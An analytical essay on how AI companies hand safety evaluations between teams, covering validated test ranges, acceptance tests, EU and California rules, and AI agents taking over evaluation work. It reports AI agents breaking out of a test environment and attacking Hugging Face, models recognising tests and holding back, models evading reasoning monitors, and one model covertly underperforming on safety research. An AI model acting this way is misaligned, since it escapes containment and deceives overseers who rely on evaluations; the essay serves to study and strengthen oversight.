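According to Obsolete, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson thought such descriptions unfair and said that the company's practices remained rigorous. A few days may be enough to run a standard set of tasks on a new model, but they leave little time to investigate a surprisingly low score, which is when outsiders most need help from somebody who knows the model.

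Outside evaluators sometimes become involved only after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published a brief investigation of the agents' behaviour in August. OpenAI has since said it is expanding its work with external evaluators. It will still need to be an intelligent customer, with enough expertise of its own to understand and judge their results.

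### Have the evaluations become worse?

Nobody appears to have shown that any of these changes made an evaluation worse. The most direct evidence would be a comparison of the old and new teams' work on the same model, and no company has published one. Outsiders can look for indirect signs, but each has other possible explanations.

| Possible sign | What is documented | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
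| Dropped tests | In 2025 OpenAI abandoned a promise to test models after training them to do better in certain risky fields | A deliberate change of policy |
| Changed methods without explanation | Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" | The company may have had reasons it did not publish |
| Missing or late reports | OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, and its report on Deep Research came weeks after release | OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not advanced enough to need one |
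| Shorter testing | The Financial Times reported a cut from months to days, and OpenAI disputed that its testing was less rigorous | Pressure to release models sooner |
| Late corrections | Anthropic found a fourth cybersecurity incident after its first search had missed it | An incorrect list of tests, not a change of staff |
| More reliance on outside help | OpenAI said in October 2026 that it was expanding its work with external evaluators | Better oversight |

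The dropped promise is probably the most relevant sign. Testing a model after extra training in biology, for instance, gives a better idea of what a determined user could achieve with it. A team that no longer understood the purpose of these slow, expensive tests might drop them, but so might a team that understood it and was short of time. Adler, who noticed the change, was pleased overall that OpenAI had updated the framework.

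The first four signs date from early 2025, after Mądry's removal and around the time of Candela's departure. The disputed change in July 2026 cannot have caused them, because it came more than a year later. The problem of Google's missing report also arose in early 2025. Competition to release models quickly would explain problems at both companies at least as well as staff turnover does.

The attack on Hugging Face is also weak evidence against the new structure. According to TNW, the breakout went undetected for months, so it began while Preparedness still had a single head. It showed serious failures of containment and monitoring, but not that an inexperienced team had misread an evaluation.

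OpenAI continued to reach unwelcome conclusions after July. In August it announced that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and paused some training. It then ran more evaluations, and its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that the model did meet the threshold, the first time the company had put any model at that level. This means Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

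This is the best evidence that OpenAI can still recognise a dangerous model. However, the attack had just made everyone more alert to cybersecurity, and a model that clearly exceeds a threshold is easier to judge than one near it. The result is also weak evidence about OpenAI's work on biological risks, which has a different leader and requires different expertise.

### The case for putting evaluators inside other teams

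OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, defended the July merger in a memo and a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Chen wrote that safety work was harder than ever to coordinate because the company was training models faster and releasing them more often. He said that safety staff closer to model development would have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

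TNW similarly argues that warnings sent to a central risk team can end up in a file without anyone acting on them, and that the people who write the assessments may not be the ones who know the models best. An evaluator who works beside the training team could learn from conversation that a tool was broken during a test or that a new training method had made the model hide its abilities. Esso's engineers lost much of this kind of contact when they left Longford, and the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case largely lacked it.

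Some precautions also have to begin before a model is finished. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes containing models during research and testing their alignment when staff start to use them internally. A separate team that received the model just before launch would be too late to do either. Dividing the work by subject also makes sense, because an expert in biology may not be able to assess cyberattacks well.

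These are good arguments for having evaluators work near the developers, but not necessarily for letting the developers' managers decide whether an unwelcome result counts. Glaese is responsible for both research and safety, so she may have to choose between a research schedule and a warning from her own staff. She may also be better able than a separate safety chief to stop a project. OpenAI's restraint over Astra suggests that the new structure can lead to a pause, though who made that decision is not public.

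Dividing the work by subject also creates a problem when a danger spans several subjects. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had hacking skills, but they also coordinated with one another and acted without permission. A cybersecurity specialist might focus on the hacking and assume that someone else was studying the coordination. Jain, who oversees all three subjects, could assign someone to look for such combinations. TNW objects that no single team now has the whole picture, although the old team failed to prevent this attack.

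## How could an AI evaluation be reassigned without losing what its team knows?

An AI company that wants to move its evaluations into product teams can borrow most of its handover methods from aerospace and nuclear work. It will usually have less time to apply them, but unlike NASA, which could not refly an old mission, it can often run an old model again to see whether the new team gets the right answer.

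### How far does the comparison hold?

AI evaluators, like the engineers who ran Crater, can get a precise number from a test that no longer applies. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which had early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, found its tests of limited use because the model so often showed signs of recognising them. A good score may then show only how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

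*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that the version OpenAI described in November 2026 showed more of these signs and scored slightly lower on some biological tests. The lower scores could mean that the model held back, not that it is worse at biology.

Experts are scarce in AI too. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the European Union's safety rules for advanced models called the market for top specialists willing to work in government "extremely tight". They wanted the EU's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. Time is also short, as it was for the shuttle's debris team, because companies often test a model just before they hope to release it.

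The comparison is weaker for how long knowledge stays useful. Crater was 37 years old when *Columbia* was lost, but an AI test can become too easy within months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that one of the company's models had reached the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. The rules also change quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July.

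Some of an old team's knowledge may not be worth saving, such as which prompts worked best on last year's model. A biologist's sense of which steps in making a weapon defeat most beginners should stay useful much longer. Evaluators need this kind of knowledge to apply one of Anthropic's thresholds, which a model meets if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. To judge that, evaluators need a good idea of what those specialists can do that other biologists can't.

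### An illustrative handover

Suppose a company's central safety team of five tests every new model for biological risk, and the company decides to give the work to five people who report to the head of product. One engineer from the central team moves with the work, and the other four members get new duties.

The company begins with a baseline of posts like the one nuclear sites keep, and adds the main judgement that each person makes:

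| Post | What its holder decides | Who could do it in the receiving team |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Whether the evidence as a whole meets a threshold | A new lead who has never made this decision |
| Biologist | Whether an answer would really help someone make a weapon | Nobody |
| Elicitation engineer | When more effort would no longer raise the score | Two engineers who know the company's products well |
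| Software engineer | Which failed runs were the equipment's fault | The engineer who moves with the work |
| Transcript reviewer | What looks like cheating or holding back | One person, half-time |

The baseline shows that the receiving team has no biologist, which a headcount would not have revealed because both teams have five people. The company therefore keeps the original team's biologist on the evaluation until it can hire another. It also asks her for the names of the outside scientists she calls when she is unsure.

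Next, the original team writes down the validated range of its test. The team has checked the test against trials in which volunteers attempted harmless laboratory tasks with and without a model's help, so it has some idea which scores correspond to real assistance.

| Condition | Validated range | What to do outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 20% to 85% | Above 85%, write harder tasks before ruling out a higher level of danger |
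| Tools | Web search only | Repeat the test with the tools that users will have |
| Signs that the model recognises the test | In under 5% of transcripts | Do not treat a low score as reassuring |
| Automatic grader | Agrees with biologists on at least 90% of a sample | Have biologists grade the answers |

The team adds the reason for each limit and a short account of its closest decisions. A limit could go out of date within a release or two, and the new team would not know this without the reason behind it.

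The receiving team then evaluates an earlier model without seeing the old scores or verdict. The company chooses a model that the public has used for a year, so some evidence of what it can do has emerged since the original evaluation. The company also reintroduces a fault that the old team once found, a setting that cut off long answers. If the receiving team reports the resulting low score without finding the fault, it is not ready to take over the evaluation.

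Repeating an old evaluation shows whether the new team can reproduce a result, but not whether it can handle an unfamiliar model. To test that, both teams separately evaluate the company's next model. Each team gives its score, verdict and reasons to an examiner outside both teams before the teams discuss their results. Until the handover is complete, the release decision is based on the original team's verdict.

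### How much may the two teams disagree?

The company should set this limit on the gap between the two teams' average scores before either team has a result, because afterwards people will be tempted to find reasons to dismiss the gap. The limit has to allow for chance. If each team runs n tasks k times with the same set-up, the standard deviation of the gap is at most √(0.5/(nk)).

With 200 tasks and five runs of each, the standard error of the gap is about 2.2 percentage points, so chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 4.4 points in at most about one comparison in twenty. With a single run of each task, that threshold rises to about 9.8 points. The imaginary company therefore pays for five runs and sets a limit of five points.

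A larger gap between the two teams' scores probably means they did something differently. If the receiving team's score is lower, it may have failed to draw out the model's full ability. If it is higher, the originating team may have been underestimating its models, and the company should welcome that finding.

The teams also have to agree on whether the model meets a threshold. They might get nearly the same score and still disagree because one team thinks the model was holding back. If they disagree, the handover waits until the examiner understands why. By the arithmetic of acceptance tests, two models are far too few to prove that the new team is competent, so the company keeps planting faults in later evaluations.

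Finally, the company names one person who can stop the release, and a deputy. Neither reports to the head of product, who will want the launch to go ahead. Evaluations can already stop a launch. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI cancelled the model's planned October 2026 release after its tests found problems with deception and with staying within users' limits. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet" the company's standard. Those problems concerned the model's behaviour, though, and a disputed judgement about biology might be harder to defend when a launch is already scheduled.

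### How much staff time would it take?

No company seems to have published the cost of such a handover. The estimate below uses one outside figure, from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations of this kind. The other figures are guesses.

| Work | Staff | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
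| Baseline of posts | 2 people for 3 days | 6 |
| Validated range and past decisions | 4 people for 5 days | 20 |
| Earlier model | Receiving team for 10 days, 2 observers for 5 | 60 |
| New model | Both teams for 20 days | 200 |
| Comparing the results | Both teams for 2 days | 20 |
| Outside examiner | 1 person for 10 days | 10 |
| Answering questions for six months | 2 former evaluators for 1 day a month | 12 |
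| Total | | 328 |

The originating team would have spent 100 of those days evaluating the new model anyway, so the handover adds about 228 person-days, or roughly a year of one person's work. That is a small amount for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, but the work must be done by a few specialists who already have too much to do.

Delay may be a bigger obstacle than cost. The steps take about 40 working days, or eight weeks, if done one after another. At the pace of early 2026, Anthropic's policy would have changed once or twice in that time, although some of the changes were minor. A company could shorten the handover by completing every step between launches except the run on the new model. It could save much more time by moving most of the old team with the work.

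### Do current rules require any of this?

The EU's Code is the most detailed on who does the evaluations. Companies can choose to follow it as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter covers only a small number of providers of the most advanced models.

Companies that sign the Code agree that their evaluation teams will combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk being evaluated. The Code suggests suitable qualifications, such as a doctorate, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field. Companies must also give these teams enough staff, computing power and engineering help, including help to fix faults that make a model look less capable than it is. In most cases, they must also appoint qualified outside evaluators.

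The receiving team in the example would fail this standard until it had a biologist. Once it hired one with a doctorate, it could probably pass, even if nobody on the team had ever run this evaluation. British nuclear rules have a similar gap.

The Code supports continuity by requiring that evaluators receive past results where appropriate. Companies must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, and must track the key decisions in their risk assessments. They must also report the foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model's safety would no longer hold, which is close to writing down the range of conditions for which that case has been validated.

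However, the Code does not expressly require a review before a company reorganises its evaluators. The nearest provision requires a company to assess its safety framework, without waiting for the annual review, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework or will do so. Losing most of a biological-risk team could well qualify, but the Code's examples are changes in how the company develops models, serious incidents and changes in risk. A company must also keep its description of who is responsible for risk up to date, but it can do that after the reorganisation.

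If the imaginary company moves its evaluators under a head of product, it would be wise to leave someone else in charge of conducting risk assessments. Under the Code's standard division of responsibility, the executive in charge of conducting them must not also run research or product development, though a company can comply in other ways. OpenAI, which put research and safety under one vice president in 2026, might have to explain how it keeps the two apart.

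California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, is less specific. Section 22757.12 of the *Business and Professions Code* requires a large developer to publish a framework describing its internal governance and its use of outside assessors. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The section sets no standard for the competence or number of evaluators and requires no review before a reorganisation. It does forbid materially misleading statements about following the framework, so a company that described a team in detail and then dissolved it would need to be careful not to mislead.

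Company frameworks could go further than the law, but none appears to promise such a review. Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, so a specific person was responsible for the policy. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, has been able to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. An outside review may reveal that a team has lost expertise, but only after the team has produced a report.

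Companies that want to add a rule on handovers could start from METR's (2025) template for safety frameworks, where it would fit with the sections on qualified evaluation teams and their resources. The EU could add the loss of an evaluation team to the Code's list of reasons for an early assessment. The people who led the drafting recommended updating the Code about every two years, so the first update would come in mid-2027.

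### AI agents as the receiving team

A company may also gradually hand an evaluation to AI agents without announcing a reorganisation. The agents might write the tasks this year, read most of the transcripts next year, and later draft the verdict.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives the best available figures. It estimates that the company's model Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

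According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July and sorted them into 542 groups at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated each kind was. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risk. The 26% estimate covers AI research in general, so it does not show how much of the evaluation work Claude leads.

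There is a good case that agents would reduce the loss of tacit expertise. They do not retire or refuse to relocate, and they record every command. An agent could search years of messages for the reason behind an old decision, which a busy newcomer would rarely do. Agents are also good at following a complete record. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which models rerun published research from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later.

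A company could also test an agent overnight on hundreds of evaluations with planted faults, whereas 29 cases might take a human team weeks. It could therefore measure an agent's miss rate far more precisely than a new employee's.

But a record of what an agent did does not always explain why. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly when researchers had told them to try. Companies also replace their models every few months. The new model will have the old one's files but may miss different problems, so a change of model should count as a reassignment and require a new acceptance test.

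Agents may also be less independent of one another than colleagues are. If a company uses the same model to run a test, grade it and check the grading, one mistaken assumption could pass through all three steps, as the belief that foam was harmless passed through two Boeing teams. An agent may even be evaluating its own successor. Anthropic's policy recommends that, if AI systems do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, developers consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse on some safety research without disclosing it.

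### Would the human evaluators keep their skills?

People who supervise agents may gradually lose the ability to do the work themselves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth of a type that can become cancerous in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall.

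Newcomers who rely on AI assistants may never acquire the skill. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026), 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67%. People who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who let it write the code. The experiment covered one short session, and nobody seems to have run a similar study on people who evaluate AI systems.

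Both results fit the evidence from Mississippi, where paramedics lost some of the value of their experience without leaving their jobs. An evaluator who stops eliciting models by hand would probably get out of practice in the same way, even if the company still listed them as qualified.

When Anthropic monitors its own agents, an automatic system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, reach a human. Sending people the most serious cases makes sense because nobody could read them all. But someone who sees only those cases has little chance to learn what an ordinary transcript looks like, or to notice a kind of problem that the system wasn't built to flag.

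A company could set aside a small part of each evaluation for people to do without AI. They might elicit the model by hand on 20 of the 200 tasks and read a random sample of transcripts before seeing the agents' conclusions. This would keep them in practice and let the company regularly compare its people with its agents. Outsiders could do some of the same work. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its employees. These evaluators would be a more useful check if they did part of the analysis themselves instead of relying on the company's agents.
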